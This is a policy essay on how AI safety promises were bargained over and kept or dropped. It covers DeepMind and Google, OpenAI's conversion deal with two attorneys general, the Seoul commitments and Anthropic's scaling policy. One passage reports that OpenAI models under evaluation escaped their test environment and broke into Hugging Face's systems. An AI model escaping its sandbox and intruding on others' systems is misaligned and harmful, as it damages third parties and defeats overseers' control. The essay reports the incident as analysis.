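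Some confidentiality was reasonable, because a board reviewing unreleased research has to see commercial secrets. But DeepMind could have protected those secrets while publishing the members' names and the number of meetings. Keeping the whole arrangement private weakened it as a check on Google. Well-known members can embarrass a company by resigning in public, which the company has to consider. If nobody knows who sits on a board, its owner can overrule it or stop calling meetings without anyone outside noticing.

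By 2021 it was unclear whether the 2014 board still existed, according to a Verge article reproduced in techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind's work now came under Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, which may have replaced that board or been a separate body that outlasted it. Either way, the council was a different kind of board from the one *1843* described, which the founders were supposed to control.

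### The attempt to win legal independence

DeepMind's senior managers also negotiated with Google for years for a legal structure of their own, in addition to the board. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in May 2021, citing people familiar with the matter. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

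They proposed several arrangements, including a legal form like those nonprofit groups use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports another, a partial spin-out from Google. These would have changed more than the 2014 terms did. An ethics board inside Google can advise or object, and if the *1843* account is right, it could also have controlled an AGI once one existed. A separate legal structure could have given DeepMind's own directors authority over its ordinary research and how that research was used, years before anyone built an AGI.

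Google called off the talks in April 2021. Hassabis gave staff the news on a video call and said an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The details of the call also come from unnamed sources, but DeepMind publicly acknowledged having explored "different structures" with its parent company. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) cites company statements that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had since moved to Google, already sat on the review board, and that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, would join it. They could argue against a project there, but Google executives had the majority.

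### What the founders could still withhold

The two negotiations differed most in what happened if the sides failed to agree. Before the sale, the founders would have kept their company and Google would not have acquired it. After the sale, Google stayed in full control of DeepMind under the arrangement the founders were trying to change. Google could keep talking for years and lose almost nothing, and no deadline forced a decision. The talks may even have helped Google, if the hope of independence persuaded people to stay.

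The founders' main remaining threat was to leave and take colleagues with them. The threat was serious because most of what Google had bought was the skill of researchers who could find work elsewhere. But the founders wanted a say over powerful AI, and resigning would have left Google in control of the research. If they had turned down the sale in 2013, they would have gone without Google's money but stayed in charge.

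Taking the staff along would also have been difficult. DeepMind's 2021 accounts show that other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, employed its workforce directly. Even if Google had granted DeepMind a separate legal structure, the new organisation would have needed Alphabet to transfer or lend it the researchers. Otherwise, it would have had to persuade them to leave one at a time, and each would have given up a secure salary without knowing how many others would follow.

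DeepMind grew more dependent on Google each year. Google covered its large losses and supplied the machines on which it trained its systems, and DeepMind needed more of those machines as the systems grew. TIME judged in 2025 that this dependence gave Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit. DeepMind still needed compute after it became central to Google's business. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* relays a 2026 report that many DeepMind researchers were frustrated by limited access to Google's own AI chips, which Google was also selling to competitors such as Anthropic.

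A developer can rely on Google's chips without being controlled by Google, as Anthropic does. Anthropic pays for the chips with revenue and investors' money, and its co-founders kept just over half of the general vote when they listed the company. DeepMind's founders had sold their company and depended on its owner for its entire budget. They could not realistically have bought it back, because its value had risen and the earlier investors, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, had already been paid.

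### The limits on military use

On paper, the ban on military use lasted longer than the plan for independence. Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018) records Google's June 2018 pledge that none of its AI would be used for harm. Google's new principles ruled out weapons but allowed other work for armed forces, which made them narrower than the promise Hassabis had made for DeepMind. Google acknowledged at the time that people might put AI to uses its makers never intended, including military ones.

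In early 2025 Google removed the section of its principles that restricted military use. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) quotes Hassabis defending the change: "Our values and our intent has not changed." He said the benefits of any military use would have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm. That is a much weaker standard than a ban, because Google decides whether the benefits are large enough. TIME reported in the same year that the 2014 pledge "is no more", and that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to militaries. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a bruising internal fight over defence contracts.

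A change in DeepMind's work had made the ban more expensive to keep. A laboratory that builds Go-playing programs can promise not to do military work without losing any customers. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind competitors (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). The combined unit built the Gemini models, which Google sells as general-purpose services. To honour the 2014 pledge, Google would have had to refuse military customers for its main AI product or maintain a separate model for them.

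### Whether the sale was decisive

The sale largely ended the founders' leverage, since they got what they wanted before it and nothing after it. But the comparison is imperfect because the later request was much bigger. Google might have refused to buy DeepMind at all in 2014 if the founders had insisted on a nonprofit structure. AI was also worth far more to Google by 2021, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it key to the company's future. An owner would have been reluctant to give up some control of such a business whenever the founders asked.

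The terms may also have failed because they were vague. "Abuse" can be interpreted in many ways, and the reported agreement on AGI would have required somebody to decide when a system counted as AGI, a decision Google could have postponed indefinitely. Yet the promise about military use was comparatively clear, and Google abandoned it too. Clearer wording would have made a breach easier to recognise, but somebody would still have needed the power and the will to act on it. DeepMind was poorly placed to do so because Google owned it and could replace its directors. The founders might have been able to sue if they had signed the agreement personally, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether they did.

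The founders may also have given up formal independence because they had gained influence in other ways. Hassabis led the merged laboratory from 2023, which put him in charge of Google's most important models instead of a separate research group. An executive in that job can delay a launch or assign more people to safety work without any contract. He could therefore still shape the technology, perhaps more than he could have as head of an independent but poorly funded DeepMind.

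Google could also reassign that influence. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Pichai put Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of daily operations, reporting directly to Pichai, and did not appoint another chief executive. Several engineers feared that the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), saying that DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

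Hassabis defended the 2025 change, but he may have opposed military work and lacked the power to stop it, or he may have changed his mind and agreed to drop the ban. In the first case, the pledge failed because it was an obsolescing bargain: Google had needed the founders' consent to buy DeepMind, but no longer needed it afterward. In the second, Google dropped a promise that Hassabis no longer wanted it to keep. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and the result for them is the same. The founders had negotiated the terms privately and could give them up the same way, and nobody else who had relied on the ban had any right to enforce it.

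## OpenAI's restructuring and two attorneys general, 2024 to 2025

Unlike Google after it bought DeepMind, OpenAI was in a weak bargaining position when it set out to turn its business into a company with ordinary shares. It needed Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California not to oppose the change. Billions of dollars from investors depended on OpenAI completing it by fixed dates, and neither attorney general faced such a deadline. In October 2025, both let the conversion go ahead in return for safety terms.

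### What the officials could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its mission became to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must use its assets for its stated purpose. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion. It therefore created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap, and the rest would go to the nonprofit.

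The conversion would change both of the nonprofit's main assets, its control of the business and its claim to profits above the cap. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too scattered to protect such assets, so the state does it for them. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta relied on a California statute that makes him responsible for supervising charitable assets. It also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI does.

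Either official could investigate the plan, object to it and ask a court to stop it. They could not be sure of winning, but a lawsuit would take time, and OpenAI had promised its investors a result by certain dates.

### The investors' deadlines

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

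SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set an earlier deadline for the restructuring. In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion, of which it planned to raise $10 billion from other investors. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out two payments, $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not replaced its capped profit rights with shares by the end of 2025, or "in certain circumstances, early 2026".

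On those terms, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion. NBC Philadelphia's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* instead has the whole round falling from $40 billion to $30 billion. The two figures agree if the other investors would have paid their $10 billion either way. Including the refundable money from 2024, OpenAI had between $16.6 billion and $26.6 billion at risk.

The deadlines were probably more flexible than those sums suggest. At the conversion, the nonprofit's stake of about 26% was worth about $130 billion, implying a value of $500 billion for the whole company. SoftBank had agreed to invest at a $260 billion valuation, so it would have given up shares at roughly half price by cutting its payment. The 2024 investors would have been asking for a refund on a stake whose value had tripled. Both had good reason to grant an extension, at least if they thought the valuation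 would survive a failed conversion.

But OpenAI also needed to raise much more money. It had said in its 2024 post that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity" to invest that much. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that serving everyone who wanted its products required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. A long dispute with the attorneys general could therefore have cost OpenAI more than the SoftBank money.

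### From the first plan to the agreements

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, a week after the funding round. OpenAI published its plan that December. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), which must balance a stated public benefit against its shareholders' interests, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science, so it would be giving up control of the technology in exchange for money.

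Critics of the plan directed their campaign at the two attorneys general, arguing in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that the officials could still protect OpenAI's charitable purpose but would lose that power under the new structure. They also pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 how important OpenAI's governance safeguards were, and that a year later the company was treating them as obstacles. Another complaint was that OpenAI had never explained how the restructuring would advance its founding purpose (ProMarket, 2025).

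On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave way and said the nonprofit would keep control of the subsidiary, which would still become a PBC. The nonprofit would also be a large shareholder. OpenAI (2025) said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Jennings's office also credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. It is hard to separate the officials' influence from the campaign's, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company over the same issue. The critics could supply arguments and publicity, but they could not put the SoftBank money at risk as the officials could.

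The remaining negotiations were about details and price. In September OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, and said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, urged both officials to reject the plan. The group argued that OpenAI's nonprofit and its subsidiary had together functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

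OpenAI gave Bonta formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. His office's agreement with the company is dated 27 October. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, and OpenAI completed the conversion. That was nine weeks before the year-end deadline, whereas deadline theory predicts a last-minute settlement. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, and the round totaled $41 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

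### The safety terms

The table lists the main terms in the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The terms Jennings announced are much the same and entitle her to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | It remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. |
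| Committee chair | The chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. He can attend all PBC board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors receive. |
| Directors' duties | On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. |
| Control | Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC needs its written approval to change the mission or sell the company. |
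| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one director besides the committee chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. |
| Resources | The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. |
| Notice | The nonprofit gives Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its own voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. |
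| Continuing oversight | Senior PBC staff meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee meet it twice a year. The PBC publishes a report on its mission at least annually. |

The rule on directors' duties is the biggest departure from ordinary company law. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the public benefit against profit, so they could defend a risky launch on the grounds that waiting would lose the company revenue. OpenAI's directors may not use that argument on safety questions.

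Several of the other terms preserved existing powers. A board resolution gave the committee its authority in September 2024, and the memorandum describes its approval right as "consistent with current practice". Without these terms, the committee could have moved to the PBC or lost its say over releases when the nonprofit gave up control. The officials used their leverage mainly to stop OpenAI from removing safeguards, which is easier than getting a company to accept new ones.

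Bonta can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco courts, and neither side can end it alone. His promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. But the memorandum sets no penalties, and it gives him notice without a veto. It lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the nonprofit's controlling shares. If the board did so, Bonta would have three weeks to study the decision and would then have to persuade a judge to stop it.

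Bonta also obtained a term for California that was unrelated to safety. The memorandum's first clause keeps both headquarters in the state, and the preamble describes the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides there.

### What Microsoft obtained

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, which Microsoft used mainly to bargain for commercial terms. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first.

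Microsoft made concessions too, giving up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and any claim to the designs of OpenAI's consumer hardware. Its stake fell from 32% to 27.5%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It had its own reason to want a deal, having also invested in the October 2024 round. But if the talks had failed, it would have kept its existing share and its exclusivity, so it could hold out for good terms.

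The attorneys general and Microsoft had similar leverage over OpenAI in the same months but used it very differently. Microsoft's terms may work against those of the attorneys general, because having to pay for another $250 billion of computing puts OpenAI under the same pressure to grow that Anthropic faces. The power to block a restructuring helps safety only if the party holding it wants safety more than the other things it could ask for.

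### Whether the officials settled for too little

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the two boards supports his view. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about what would keep the nonprofit independent.

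Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter, regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. It objects that the conversion removed the cap on profits, which would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became extremely powerful. The nonprofit received a very large stake but gave up its claim to everything above the cap. Still, the group considers the directors' duty on safety the most important concession the officials won.

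In the officials' defence, a refusal could have led to a lawsuit they might have lost. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a May 2025 letter that it was complying with the law and that many of its opponents' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". In their petition, the opponents had also raised the questions of how far Bonta's authority reached and whether California or Delaware law applied. Courts usually decide disputes about how a company is run under the law of the state where it is registered, which made Bonta's position less secure than Jennings's. If the officials had lost, OpenAI could have gone back to its first plan and kept none of these terms.

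A lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI even if it failed, though, because a case filed in October would probably still have been in the courts at the end of December, when SoftBank's condition fell due. Meanwhile, the nonprofit would have remained in control under the old structure, which the critics preferred anyway. According to Not For Private Gain's November 2025 update, Jennings later said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", and OpenAI had to take that seriously.

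The officials could therefore probably have won somewhat more, especially on points that would have been easy for OpenAI to accept. They could have insisted on several nonprofit-only directors from the first day, a paid staff for the committee, or publication of the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Keeping the cap on profits would have been much harder to win, because removing it was one of the main purposes of the conversion, and OpenAI might have preferred to go to court.

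### What has tested the terms since

The committee has delayed releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models." He said that its requests for more information had held up a model at other times, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that the public did not know when or why the committee had acted. Since the committee already had these powers in 2024, some of the delays may have preceded the agreements. Kolter did not describe the committee permanently stopping a release. When OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, press reports attributed the decision to the company's internal safety tests.

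The most serious test of the agreements came during internal work rather than at a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agreements give the committee oversight of OpenAI's model development, but they explicitly give it the power to stop only releases. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

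The committee's part-time directors can act only on what they learn, and they seem to have had little help. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives a nonprofit committee the final say over releases.

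The group assessed 20 commitments. It rated five as kept and presumed another eight were being kept, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It judged three potentially broken, including the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety questions, and one partly kept. The remaining three were uncertain or not yet due. One of these was the promise to appoint a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. By September OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but both sat on both boards. The group is a critic of OpenAI, but a neutral assessor would also have had difficulty judging compliance, because OpenAI had published neither the committee's contract nor its first annual report on the mission.

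A stock listing could give Bonta another chance to bargain, at a time when OpenAI would want to reassure investors. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that can vote on directors, and Bonta must receive notice before the nonprofit agrees to any material cut in its own rights. If the listing left those rights unchanged, the memorandum would not give him this chance.

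#### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, before the restructuring. By the time of the trial, he was asking for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 conversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

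On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland decided after less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims.

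The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it is poor evidence of how the attorneys general would have done in court. A suit they filed in 2025 would have challenged a plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024, so it could hardly have been too late. Musk said that he would appeal.

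## Early safety pledges and what became of them, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI accepted the attorneys general's terms because the attorneys general could hold up a deal it needed. Governments have also asked for promises much earlier, when developers had little reason to refuse because the promises would require almost nothing of them for years. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised the UK and South Korean governments that they would publish plans for managing severe risks, and would not build or release models whose risks they could not control. Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Ten of the sixteen companies had published a plan by the end of 2025. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, as its models approached thresholds that would have required much stricter safeguards.

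### The Seoul commitments

AI companies made their safety pledges at the AI Seoul Summit, and the UK government published them on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The law firm Freshfields explained in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each company agreed to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies' promises, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

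Publishing a framework takes some staff time, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. Holding back a model could leave a company without its main product, and each company would set its own threshold and judge whether a model had crossed it.

The two governments had little to withhold from a company that broke its pledge, because they had offered publicity and a place at a summit, and the companies had both as soon as they signed. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four leading developers had agreed at the previous summit to let outsiders test their models before release, but three had reportedly not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by April 2024. When the magazine asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

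Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. The table shows when the original sixteen published their frameworks. The last column shows how many of nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, METR found in each framework in December 2025.

| Original signatory | Framework published | Elements, out of nine |
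|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI, Google | Before the Seoul summit | 9 each |
| Meta, Microsoft, G42 | After the summit | 9 each |
| Amazon | After the summit | 8 |
| xAI | After the summit | 6 |
| Naver | After the summit | 5 |
| Cohere | After the summit | 4 |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | None by December 2025 | None |

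Three companies had published before the summit, so they did not have to do anything new to keep the promise to publish. Seven more published by the deadline, several of them in the final week, as expected from the deadline effect. The other six missed the deadline and were still not on METR's list ten months later. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project reported that most of the signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they had promised. The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty for falling short.

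The later frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and G42 contained all nine elements, as the three early ones did. But Cohere's lacked both capability thresholds and conditions for halting a launch or a training run, which were the substance of the Seoul promise. METR's comparison is generous, because it used the versions in force in December 2025, which companies had had time to improve, and it recorded only whether an element was present, not how good it was. That may be why Meta did well on METR's count after The Midas Project had found it lacking.

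The promise to publish still had some value. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A promise that is easy to make can be worth obtaining early if legislators turn it into a duty before the companies want to abandon it. But the duty is only as strict as the framework, which the company can still rewrite.

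### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind. It was based on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon would need level 3 safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original condition as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

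This committed Anthropic to very little in 2023, when its models were essentially chat programs. It was also promising to meet some standards that it had not yet written. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

The policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet the level 3 standard, the company developed classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic kept its promise the first time it applied, activating the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and later described the cost as reasonable. In the same month, it made the promise slightly easier to keep by amending a footnote so that level 3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model's weights.

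The next requirement in Anthropic's old policy would have been harder to meet. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, the company removed both the threshold and its commitment to make the case.

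### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what the company thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but the more demanding future ones, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following those alone.

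Anthropic offered more information instead of a promise to pause. It would publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it could miss without breaking the policy. Every three to six months, it would publish a Risk Report explaining whether it believed the benefits of its models justified their dangers. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether to go ahead. If their argument relied heavily on competitors' models already being dangerous, they would also need approval from the board and the trust that elects most of the directors.

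In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then hold the model back until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but this promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards.

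Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. A developer that is far ahead can wait without losing many customers, so Anthropic kept the promise to delay where delay would hurt its business least. There is also a safety argument for this limit, since a delay by the leader postpones the most dangerous model, but if one of several equals waits, the others may still release similar models on schedule.

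#### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's safety policy had always allowed it to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would also have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

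OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A release is public, whereas Anthropic could have invoked its clause over a competitor's dangerous model that was still in training. But both companies would decide for themselves whether the competitor's safeguards were good enough. If several developers have such clauses, one careless release could allow all of them to loosen their requirements.

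Under the earlier policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and needed evidence that a competitor was careless before it could lower them. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and needs to tighten them only if it is far ahead or competitors are doing better. Because nobody usually knows much about a competitor's safeguards, version 3.0 removes a requirement to keep strict safeguards that would have applied most of the time.

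### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be badly specified. The old policy required a yes or no at each threshold, and Anthropic often could not give one. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing those tests did not prove them dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

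A self-judged threshold also gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it, if admitting it means an expensive upgrade or a pause. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's justifications, and it is a serious problem for any pledge of this type.

The other reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that meeting the highest security standard it had set out was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

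The argument about competition was just as plausible in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and wrote a clause about them into the first version of the policy. By 2026, however, a pause might soon be necessary and would be far more expensive. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had expected governments to take the danger more seriously as models improved, and that they had not. So it had made its promise partly because it assumed others would have joined it by the time keeping the promise became expensive.

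Critics concluded that the promise had never constrained Anthropic, because the company could drop it when it began to matter. As thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some decided that no AI developer's safety promises were worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member saying that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the pledge had hardly been a commitment in Schelling's sense, since the board could change the policy whenever it liked and would face only criticism.

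Williams and Freund took a view between the two. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also noted that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was more binding than it was. That belief probably helped the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. A company gets that benefit when it makes a promise, and most of the benefit remains even if the company later drops the promise.

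The critics are right about the pause, but their conclusion is too sweeping for the policy as a whole, which did lead Anthropic to build its level 3 safeguards. Anthropic has also made sacrifices that no pledge required. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic with a list of them, including the delay of its Mythos model, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit. Outsiders may benefit if Anthropic uses that freedom, but they cannot make it do so.

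### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

One of the new policy's remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

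METR had access to the unredacted version of the report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, went further and wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

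On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The declaration came in an amendment to its share filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing, which may have given Anthropic a stronger reason to disclose its conclusion than the policy did. Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts METR had seen, so METR could not publish them and the public could not check the basis for the decision.

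Under the old policy, a finding like this could have forced Anthropic to choose between much stronger safeguards and a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic had to carry out plans it had already announced, such as keeping records of all important AI development work and testing its models more systematically for dangerous tendencies. Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks that month, but Amodei described the delay as proactive rather than a response to a safety risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

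## The EU code of practice and dates set by law, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without anyone else's agreement, but a developer cannot rewrite the European Union's AI Act on its own. The Act came into force in August 2024 and set dates for new duties on companies that build general-purpose models, which are behind chatbots and many other products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then let those companies help shape a code of practice on how to comply, and most of the leading Western developers signed it. The Commission received its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026, but by early December it had used them only to ask questions.

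### The law and the code

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

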